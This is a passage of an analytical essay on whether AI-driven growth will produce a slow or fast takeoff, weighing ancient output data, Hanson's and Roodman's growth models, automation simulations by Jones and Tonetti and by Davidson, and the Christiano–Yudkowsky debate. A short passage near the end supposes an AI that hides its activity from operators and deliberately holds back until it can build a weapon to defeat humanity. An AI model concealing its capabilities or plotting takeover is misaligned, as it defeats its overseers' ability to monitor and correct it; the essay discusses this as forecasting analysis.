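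- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC output doubled in 6,000 years, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000.

The second case is less certain because few figures exist for the years before it. AI Impacts extrapolated from the pace of growth at the time. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so at that rate the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Farming began around 9000 BC, early in this second period.

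In a third, similar case, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. This technically doesn't count as skipping the slower doubling, because output had already doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, and part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

In May 2020, AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind these results was "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there when the page was last changed that September. So the spreadsheet is a poor check on the two exceptions, though the underlying figures are a bigger problem.

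### Where the ancient figures come from

DeLong made his estimates in 1998 by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. He reprinted his account of them in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). Nobody recorded incomes for most of this period, so he inferred them. Before about 1500, better technology mostly increased population rather than income, and population grew very slowly, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. Skeletons support this, since men in preindustrial farming societies were about six inches shorter than men today. DeLong admits that this procedure amounts to making up data "out of thin air".

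DeLong estimated income at particular dates using a relationship from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that this relationship comes from a time when societies were escaping subsistence and may not hold for earlier societies that were stuck at subsistence. DeLong's method has average income rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and AD 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

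The method also exaggerates accelerations. Output that doubles in 6,000 years grows by about 0.01% a year, and output that doubles in 1,000 years grows by about 0.07%. If population growth rose from the first rate to the second, DeLong's formula would add about $70 to estimated income per person, or roughly a sixth of a subsistence income of $400, without any direct evidence that people had become richer.

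The population figures are weak too. The main source is a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane describes its numbers for most countries before 1500 as little more than guesses. Different authors' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that the authors copied and adjusted one another's work, so their agreement is weak evidence.

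Small errors matter because a doubling is a ratio of two estimates. If each estimate could be off by 30% in either direction, a recorded doubling might be actual growth by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 3.7.

Equitable Growth mentions one source that puts the population in 5000 BC at about eight times the usual figure. If that source were right, population would have doubled at least three times between 10,000 and 5000 BC, and the 1,000-year doubling after 4000 BC would no longer be an exception. But those earlier doublings would be, because growth before 10,000 BC was so slow. The claim that growth jumped at some point after farming began is therefore more certain than either date for the jump.

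### Hanson's growth modes

One reading of the long record treats such jumps as its main feature. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He used DeLong's series with different population figures for the remotest dates. If *x* is what the old mode would produce and *y* is what the new one would, total output is

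(*x*^*p* + *y*^*p*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 the two add up. A higher *p* makes the change from one mode to the next more abrupt, and a *p* close to zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | *p* for the change to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

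An instant switch between growth modes skips the slower doubling whenever the new doubling time is less than a quarter of the old one. Farming's doubling time was about 1/250 of hunting's, and the change was sharp enough that the slower doubling was skipped even with some overlap between the modes. On Hanson's curve, output rises by a little under 60% in the 4,400 years before the first 1,100-year doubling begins. This agrees with AI Impacts' finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because both rely on DeLong.

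The industrial revolution is a borderline case, although the growth rate eventually rises by a factor of more than 100. On the same curve, the first 150-year doubling runs from about 1614 to 1764. Output had risen by 86% over the previous 600 years, just short of the slower doubling. The first 50-year doubling begins around 1800, after output had nearly tripled in 200 years, so the slower doubling clearly came first.

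Hanson estimated that if another transition sped up growth by as much as past ones did, the new growth mode would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Such a transition would be a fast takeoff. Even if the new mode took over as gradually as industry did, with output growing at 5% a year beforehand, output would rise by only about half in the four years before it first doubled within a year.

A less extreme new mode could pass the test. If AI's output is added to an economy growing by 3% a year, as in the earlier example, takeoff is fast only if AI's output doubles in less than about seven months. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano considers an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth, and it would add more a year or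 two later. He therefore thinks growth modes are unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition.

Hanson's extrapolation rests on very few cases. One of his three past accelerations is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output, so only two, farming and industry, are transitions between economic modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason to expect the series to follow a regular pattern, though it accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. Hanson's industrial mode also implies that world output should now be growing by almost 6% a year, about twice the actual rate.

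### Roodman's accelerating trend

Roodman reads the same history as one accelerating trend with random shocks. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock,

where *Y* is world output, *s* reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and *δ* allows for a constant rate of decay or growth. Growth is exponential on average if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if it is positive.

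*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a series for world output that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, calculated as four million people times $400 each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Its estimate of 0.55 for *B*, mentioned earlier, has a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling on the underlying trend takes about 68% as long as the last, well above the quarter that the test requires. The trend would fail the test only if *B* were above 2, and Roodman's estimates for world output range from about 0.4 to 0.6, even when he changes the ancient figures or uses DeLong's.

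When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047. On a smooth curve with that end date, the four-year doubling would run from about 2034 to 2038 and the one-year doubling would begin around 2044, so takeoff would be slow.

Random shocks can make individual histories much less regular than the underlying trend. Of twenty histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BC, one reached infinite output by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. A history with a long stagnation followed by a lucky surge could skip the slower doubling even though the trend would not.

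### Criticism of the accelerating trend

World output has grown too steadily over the past century to fit Roodman's trend. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. On the smooth curve that ends in 2047, world output should be growing by about 9% a year in 2026, nearly three times the actual rate.

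The predicted date of infinite output also keeps moving later. Roodman's model gives a median of 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines* compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

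Roodman's own checks show the industrial revolution doesn't fit well either. Using only data up to 1700, he simulated many possible paths to 1820, and actual output was higher than in about 95% of them. It was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. Independent shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in one direction. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, but he leaves open whether the recent slowdown is permanent.

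In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that the evidence shows steady acceleration even before industrialization. When he fitted a similar equation to population up to 1700, his range for the exponent was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Christiano replied that growth must have sped up at some point. Population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, but the usual estimates imply about fortyfold. His argument shows that growth accelerated, but not whether it did so smoothly or in a few jumps.

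### How much the precedents can support

On Roodman's figures, world output has doubled between fifteen and sixteen times since 10,000 BC. AI Impacts identifies two cases where output skipped the slower doubling, or about one in eight doublings, but both were part of the spread of farming. That single episode is too little evidence to estimate the probability of this happening with AI, especially since its dates and size depend on guesses about population.

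Output has probably skipped a slower doubling before, so novelty is a weak argument against a fast takeoff. Growth has also accelerated so much over the long run that the steady rates of the past century are a poor reason to rule out another acceleration. In the discussion with Garfinkel, Christiano's conclusion from the history is "maybe, maybe not", and he looks to current technology for better evidence.

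Even clear evidence of a jump in ancient times would reveal little about how abrupt a modern one would feel. A 1,000-year doubling spans about forty generations, none of which would have noticed much growth. The timing of growth also doesn't determine when power changes hands, since Europeans conquered much of the Americas before industrial growth began.

Hanson suggests that the change from hunting to farming was sharp because the two competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting. The change to industry was gradual, in his account, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better tools. If he is right, the order of the doublings will depend partly on whether AI replaces the existing economy or still needs much of it in order to grow.

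## What growth models imply for the order of the doublings

The simplest way to model AI's effect on growth is to treat AI as a second economy and add its output to that of the human economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses this model to argue that gradual progress in AI could still fail the doubling test, because AI's output would be too small to matter until shortly before it overtook human output. A reply to the essay, evidently by Christiano, works out when that would happen.

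### AI output added to human output

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, *A*, multiplies by *m* every year. World output is 1 + *A* now and will be 1 + *mA* in a year. The first one-year doubling starts when

1 + *mA* = 2(1 + *A*), and so *A* = 1/(*m* − 2).

If human output is constant at 1 and AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so world output has grown from 1.012 to 2, a factor of 1.98. If human output instead grows by 0.4% a year, world output doubles over those four years. With human growth of 3% a year, it rises by a factor of 2.19, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. World output has then risen by about 50% in four years, or 67% with human growth of 3% a year, so takeoff is fast.

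| Yearly multiple of AI output (*m*) | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Rise in world output over the previous four years | The same with 3% human growth | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | – | – | neither |
| 2.5 | 2 | × 2.85 | × 3.13 | slow |
| 3 | 1 | × 1.98 | × 2.19 | on the border |
| 4 | 0.5 | × 1.50 | × 1.67 | fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | × 1.12 | × 1.26 | fast |

With 3% human growth, the border lies at about *m* = 3.2, which corresponds to the seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier. If AI output only doubles each year, annual world growth approaches 100% without reaching it, so world output never doubles within one year.

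Whether takeoff is slow depends on *m* in the last few years before AI output rivals human output. AI output could grow tenfold a year while it is tiny and still produce a slow takeoff if *m* later fell to 2.5. Christiano thought AI output was growing by more than threefold a year when he wrote, but he gave several reasons to expect slower growth later. Part of the current pace comes from rapidly rising investment, which is hard to keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. AI progress also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the supply of AI researchers would not double research output.

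Two other factors could raise *m* in the run-up to transformative AI. Most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. A few million AI researchers could then speed up AI progress a great deal, even though their output would be small compared with that of billions of human workers. Running more copies of today's AI adds little economic value, but Christiano expects extra copies eventually to be worth at least as much as extra workers. If so, AI's economic value would grow faster than its computing power during that period.

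Simple addition also leaves out that people and AI can make each other more productive. If they do, output is larger than the sum of what each would produce alone, and weak AI adds more to growth early on. Christiano thought even modest complementarity of this kind would slow takeoff significantly. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of it, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant in the discussion thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, but would expect a slow takeoff if persuaded otherwise.

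### When one task holds back another

Economists usually represent complementarity with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts *X*₁ and *X*₂, output is

*Y* = (½*X*₁^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*X*₂^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one task can replace the other. When it is very large, the amounts simply add up, as in the last model. When it is below one, both tasks are essential, and an unlimited amount of one still gives only a limited output. At *σ* = ½ the formula simplifies to

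*Y* = 2 / (1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂).

Suppose an economy designs and builds houses, with half its workers on each task. The amounts of design and building both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then lets the same designers produce a thousand times as many designs. Output rises only to 2 / (0.001 + 1), or about 1.998, because builders have become the bottleneck. Even unlimited designs could not raise it above 2.

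However, if designers retrain as builders until the workforce reaches the split that maximizes output, output rises to 3.76, with a ceiling of 4. Workers' ability to move between tasks matters almost as much here as the elasticity.

The effect on the doubling test depends on timing. Suppose productivity in design doubles every year for ten years, making design about a thousand times cheaper. If the designers stay in design, output rises by 88% in the first four years and never doubles. If they move to other work, output rises by 156% in those four years, which completes a four-year doubling, but it grows by only 37% in the fastest year. Neither path contains a one-year doubling, so the test classifies neither as slow or fast. If the whole thousandfold improvement came within a single year and workers moved immediately, output would more than triple in that year, and takeoff would be fast.

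A general formula for such ceilings appears in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If AI performs without limit the tasks that make up a fraction *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Software is about 2% of US output, so at that elasticity, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. They estimate that all the cognitive work AI might take over makes up a third of output, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by 18%.

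These figures are weaker evidence against a dramatic acceleration than they seem, because they assume that displaced workers do no other work. If those workers could do the remaining work as well as whoever does it now, output would be larger by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The 18% gain would become 78%, and automating 95% of the economy would raise output 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. A few remaining human tasks therefore limit output much less if almost everyone can move into them.

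The same reasoning applies to a recent model by Konrad Kording and a co-author, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors. The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and output levels off however much AI expands. If it levels off at less than twice what it is today, neither doubling occurs. A higher ceiling would allow a four-year or even a one-year doubling, depending on how quickly output approached it. Robots that removed the physical bottleneck would change the result altogether.

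### Why growth accelerates slowly in Jones and Tonetti's model

A ceiling on output doesn't show how fast the economy would approach it, or what happens as AI takes over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole process, using the history of automation in the United States to set the pace. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper.

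When firms switch a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people. In American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks left to people would have held back total output.

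Those estimates rely on ChatGPT's Deep Research, which the two economists asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one at various dates. By this measure, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually proceeded at half that rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The projections use the same estimates, so they are also sensitive to errors in the measured rate of automation.

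To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds new ideas, which improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two settings for how quickly machines improve. They also vary what eventually happens to the last human tasks: machines take over all of them by some date, all but a share that shrinks towards zero, or all but 3%.

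When machines improve as they have in private business generally, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than without the acceleration. What happens to the last human tasks makes almost no visible difference for 75 years. If the human share shrinks towards zero, growth in income per person eventually approaches 19% a year. With population growth of 1%, output would then double in just under four years but never in one, so the test would not classify this future as slow or fast, even after far more than a century.

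In the other setting, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti compare this to a quantity *X* whose growth rate is proportional to *X*^1.06. Each time *X* doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^1.06, or about 2.1. That is well below the limit of four for hyperbolic curves, so takeoff is slow on this approximation. If some essential tasks do always need people, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

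The acceleration is slow because every improvement in machines makes the tasks they already do less important. For example, once designs are nearly free, better design software hardly matters, and further growth depends on machines that can build. Growth becomes explosive only after machines can do the last tasks that limit output.

Jones and Tonetti regard their two settings as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. But growth could be faster than in their fast setting, which assumes that AI spreads through the economy as computers did, with firms automating one task after another over decades. If a single technology learned most human tasks within a few years, the bottlenecks would disappear in much quicker succession, and the past record of any one industry would be a poor guide.

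Economists' estimates for the next decade alone tend to be even smaller. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7. Neither estimate would produce either doubling. The 2025 models that Jones and Tonetti survey differ on what happens later. Some, including one by Davidson and three colleagues and another by the research group Epoch AI, allow explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. B. Jones, who is not the Jones who co-wrote the simulation, suggests that bottlenecks could limit growth even when AI automates research.

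### Why full automation changes the result

Automating most tasks differs from automating all of them because of which inputs an economy can make more of. In the usual models, output depends on machines, workers and technology. An economy can build more machines, but without more workers each new machine adds less than the last because nobody is free to run it, so machines alone can't sustain growth.

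In his 2021 report, Davidson uses this to explain both the long acceleration of the past and the steady growth since. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer produced extra workers, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI that could do everything workers do would restore this loop, because people could use extra output to fund more AI, which would produce more ideas and raise output again.

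A review of economists' work on the subject, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, starts from the extreme case in which machines can replace people perfectly:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*.

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are the yearly output of each machine and each worker. If the economy puts a share *s* of output into new machines, then once machines produce nearly everything, output grows by about *sA* a year, ignoring wear and tear. For example, if each machine produces half its own value each year and the economy reinvests 60% of output, output grows by 30% a year. With technology fixed at that level, output doubles within four years but never within one, so full automation alone is not enough to produce either a fast or a slow takeoff.

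If technology also improves, *A* rises and growth speeds up. In a fully automated economy, output is *AK* and the number of machines grows at the rate *sA*. For that rate to double, *A* has to double, which by itself doubles output. Growth from adding machines can therefore speed up by at most a factor of two with each doubling of output, which is also within the limit of four. Unless *A* leaps upwards, an economy that is already fully automated and growing at a moderate pace will have a slow takeoff. In this model, a fast takeoff has to come either from such a leap or from the transition to full automation. The transition would have to carry growth past 19% a year and up to 100% in less time than a four-year doubling needs.

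Natural resources might prevent the explosion. Some resources, such as land, are in fixed supply, and if production strictly required them, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a hard limit is close. Natural resources account for less than 5% of output, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. They instead examine a softer limit, in which resources keep a constant share of income. Growth then settles at

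*g*_*Y* = *g*_*A* / (1 − *α*),

where *g*_*A* is the rate at which technology improves and *α* is the share of income that does not go to natural resources. With *α* at 95%, output grows twenty times as fast as technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, output doubles about every three and a half years, so four-year doublings become normal. A one-year doubling would require technology to improve by about 3.5% a year. Between roughly 0.9% and 3.5%, the four-year doubling arrives and the one-year doubling never does.

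Automating research without automating production has less certain effects. Trammell and Korinek find that growth may accelerate if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but could stay bounded if research has limits that extra researchers can't overcome. They regard full automation of production as a much more reliable reason to expect rapid growth. They also argue that full automation doesn't need a breakthrough, because as long as someone can build machines that do all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying.

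Davidson concluded in 2021 that economic growth above 30% a year before 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He considered stagnation plausible too, because new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers may stop growing. The order of the doublings depends on how growth rises from 3% to 30% a year and whether it then reaches 100%, so a model has to simulate the transition to automation year by year.

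### Davidson's path from 20% to 100% automation

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) does this with the simulation behind the three-year forecast mentioned earlier. The forecast covers the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by value, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means firms would find the change profitable and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. AI therefore counts as able to automate a task before anyone has used it to do so.

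The simulation measures the distance between the two points in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI able to do 20%, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times possible. Effective compute grows as developers spend more and as chips and software improve. AI speeds up all three by doing some of the research and enlarging the economy that pays for it.

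With Davidson's best guesses, the model takes about twelve years to go from 20% to 100% without help from AI, and about five years with it. He also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The rise took less than 2.9 years in half of them, under ten months in one in ten, and more than twelve years in another one in ten.

The model calculates output with the same kind of production function as the house-building example, with an elasticity of about two-thirds. If AI takes over half of all tasks and does no more of them than people did, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. If AI does unlimited amounts of its half, output rises eightfold. Open Philanthropy gives both ends of this range for several levels of automation.

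| Tasks automated | Output if AI only matches people | Output if AI does unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 1.25 | × 1.95 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 8 |
| 75% | × 4 | × 64 |

Suppose automation goes from nothing to everything at a steady pace over *N* years, with no other source of growth. When *r* years remain, people still do a fraction *r*/*N* of the tasks. Given the gains above, output is then *N*/*r* times its starting level if AI only matches people, and (*N*/*r*)³ times if AI is unlimited. These are hyperbolic curves with *a* = 1 and *a* = 3. The one-year doubling starts two years before the end on the first curve and 4.8 years before the end on the second. Output has doubled by then only if *N* is at least four years on the first curve and about six on the second. So takeoff is slow if automating the whole economy takes longer than roughly four to six years, and fast if it takes less.

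This explains why two groups of economists using similar equations can reach opposite conclusions. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation continues for decades, while Davidson's median estimate for automating the last four-fifths of cognitive tasks is about three years. Physical work makes the comparison less exact, because Davidson's full model reserves some tasks for equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Even with that bottleneck, his self-described wild guess is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise output about sixfold, which is more than two doublings.

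Open Philanthropy also reports the median doubling time of world output across all the simulations at several points along the way.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of world output | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

The table doesn't give growth for the years in between, but if we interpolate smoothly, the first one-year doubling starts a little less than two years before full automation. Output would have risen by roughly 75% to 90% over the previous four years, so this narrowly counts as a fast takeoff under the doubling test, even though AI improves continuously throughout. A slightly longer transition would make it a slow one. Each figure is a separate median, so the table doesn't describe any single simulated history. The simulations with the shortest transitions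 are almost certainly fast takeoffs and those with the longest slow.

In Astral Codex Ten's experiments with an online version of the model, the explosion disappeared when extra researchers added very little or when bottlenecks almost completely dominated. According to the essay, such settings are hard to reconcile with real economies, but a hundred million AI researchers would be an unusual workforce and might face unusual bottlenecks.

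The assumption about how hard it is to build human-level AI matters more. When Davidson reran the simulations with a much lower estimate of the computation needed to build it, the median time from 20% to 100% fell to 1.7 years, partly because cheap training leaves developers more room to increase their spending quickly. By the rule above, a transition that short would produce a fast takeoff.

The model also omits delays between building an AI system and using it, so Open Philanthropy warns that the growth rates in the table are probably too high. Davidson kept three years as his median after allowing for delays and possible jumps in AI progress, but he widened the range. He gave a 20% chance of less than about ten months and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

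Delays that slowed every AI system equally would spread growth over more years and make a slow takeoff more likely. But if caution and regulation mainly held back weaker systems, as in the earlier example of deployment lag, they would make a fast takeoff more likely. Davidson thinks most of AI's effect on the world might come quite suddenly, after AI has surpassed people. In that case, the four-year doubling that weaker systems could have produced would never appear in the output figures.

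## The prediction that output stays on trend until a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky expects AI's effect on the economy to come even more suddenly than Davidson does. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he expected growth to stay near its usual rate, which he remembered as about 5%, until an AI killed everyone within seconds and began using the world's matter for its own ends, so no statistician would ever record a year of extraordinary growth. He rejected the idea that a fast takeoff means growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000%. If the AI's own production counts as output, his scenario is a fast takeoff, and he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

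Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week later, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting. Yudkowsky called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew. It adds up more small things than almost any other figure, and goods pass through many stages of production, so a large improvement at one stage hardly moves the total. He therefore expects output to give little warning of a fast takeoff. He thinks AI will barely affect output until AI can bypass the existing economy altogether, for instance by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves.

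### Thresholds in usefulness

Christiano's argument depends on a slightly worse AI having almost as large an effect as a better one. Yudkowsky thinks large effects often appear only past a threshold, as with the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it reached criticality, the reactor was nearly the same pile of material, but it couldn't sustain a chain reaction.

The behaviour of a reactor depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. At *k* = 0.999, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000, before the reaction dies out. At *k* = 1.001, the total has no limit. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has grown by a factor of about 22,000 at *k* = 1.001 and shrunk by about the same factor at *k* = 0.999. In his comparison with self-improving AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

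A threshold like this doesn't by itself make the change sudden. At *k* = 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That happens quickly in a reactor because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If an AI needed a week for each round of improvement, 693 rounds would take about 13 years. For AI to improve suddenly, either the rounds must be very short or *k* must rise well above one soon after crossing it.

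Christiano's reply was similar. He said one can ask how long any AI system would take to improve itself to an overwhelming level without human help, and he guessed that this time halves every year. If so, a system that would need two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that would need two years, and the earlier system would have finished long before then. Cotra suggested that the two men disagreed about what happens when self-improvement first becomes possible. Yudkowsky expected the time required to drop from infinity to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

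Yudkowsky's best example from AI itself is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players. It broke the trend in playing strength even though it added few new techniques. Christiano calculated that earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, and that AlphaGo's successor stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and a measurement method that overstated the program's strength, he still thought it was about ten years ahead of trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had previously invested in Go, and argued that such jumps become much rarer once a technology matters commercially.

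Yudkowsky also pointed out that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company had most of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. These cases show that small differences can decide who wins a market. They are weaker evidence about economic output, because Amazon grew large over many years and took much of its business from other shops.

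Another threshold concerns concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to behave well until it can hide everything. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, its best plan is to hold back for a year, during which economic growth is lower than it could have been. Holding back might hide the last year or so of progress, but it can't explain why earlier systems, too weak to plan this, would have had no effect on growth either.

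### Rules that keep AI out of the economy

Yudkowsky thinks law and bureaucracy would keep most useful AI out of the economy. He notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time when approval takes years. Cars that can handle 99% of road situations would be safe in a new city that kept out other traffic, but nobody builds such cities. Flawless machine translation would not remove the laws that stop people from moving to another country for work. He thinks that in a world with open borders and no restrictions on housing or medicine, output might well double before the strongest AI arrived, though perhaps not within four years.

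Christiano and Cotra replied that he was looking at the wrong industries. Housing and health care are slow to change and have little effect on the rest of the economy, so nobody expects them to lead an acceleration. Christiano's candidates were factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to let companies build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would.

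In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a follow-up conversation, the researcher Carl Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector and found large areas where existing rules would allow automation.

| Sector | Rough size in 2021 | Openings for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions of dollars | robotic factories, which can locate wherever rules are friendly |
| Finance | over $1 trillion | sales and management |
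| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | about $1 trillion | taking orders and tracking stock |
| Software | almost $500 billion | writing code, which is almost unregulated |
| Warehouses and logistics | hundreds of billions | robots that move and pack goods |
| Driving | hundreds of billions | self-driving vehicles, once they are as safe as people |

Shulman added that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could carry out an AI's advice. He thought that AI able to sell products, counsel people and coach manual workers could more than double output, even if the remaining sectors held growth back. He accepted that the weaknesses that kept such AI from fully automating AI research would also limit it in other work.

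Yudkowsky said this list contained cheerful developments but no disasters. He said the same reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would build vaccine factories and sell Covid vaccines well before American regulators approved any. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth figures already include the normal amount of folly. He argued that AI could lose a typical share of its potential to such mistakes and still have a very large effect.

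Yudkowsky and Shulman also disagreed about demand. Yudkowsky doubted that Amazon would ship ten times as many goods if its warehouses became ten times cheaper to run. Shulman replied that Amazon could still gain plenty of market share. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for world output, because sales that Amazon takes from a rival add little to the total.

If regulation limits half of the world economy to 3% growth a year, the other half has to grow by 30% a year for world output, measured at today's prices, to double in four years. If it limits four-fifths, the remaining fifth has to grow by 53% a year. Regulation therefore makes a four-year doubling harder but doesn't rule it out, unless the restricted industries are also bottlenecks for the others. Governments may also loosen the rules as the stakes rise. A government that won't change its planning laws for an extra 1% of growth might do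 so when a neighbouring economy is growing by 20%.

### Prototypes that run ahead of products

Rules can't delay an AI that never needs to go on sale. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, built by a project aiming at general intelligence. Its makers would see obvious commercial uses, but the takeoff would happen before they had a product.

Yudkowsky also thought the prototype might come from an unfashionable approach. Companies could be investing a trillion dollars in AI while one group spent a billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. The Wright brothers' spending on their aeroplane was similarly small compared with what people were spending on other vehicles. He thought Christiano's forecast assumes that investors have already found every promising approach, and that investors usually haven't done so in the past.

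Christiano answered that inventions of this kind start out weak. The Wright brothers' airplane needed years of improvement before it mattered, and by then the aircraft industry had many competitors. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels and most other technologies, and said Yudkowsky was in effect predicting another atomic bomb. Even the bomb came from a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. In his view, if an AI that could end the world might come from nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come from nowhere too.

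Yudkowsky attributes the missing products to regulation, which he says blocks them but can't block the AI. His prediction about output depends on both claims. Without the regulatory barriers, companies would sell earlier prototypes and growth would rise. The barriers would merely keep growth slow if no prototype could bypass the economy.

Christiano accepted that one version of this story is coherent, though he thought it unlikely. In that version, AI would have almost no physical effect on the economy until it had taken over AI research, and software would then improve too fast for factories and power stations to respond. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

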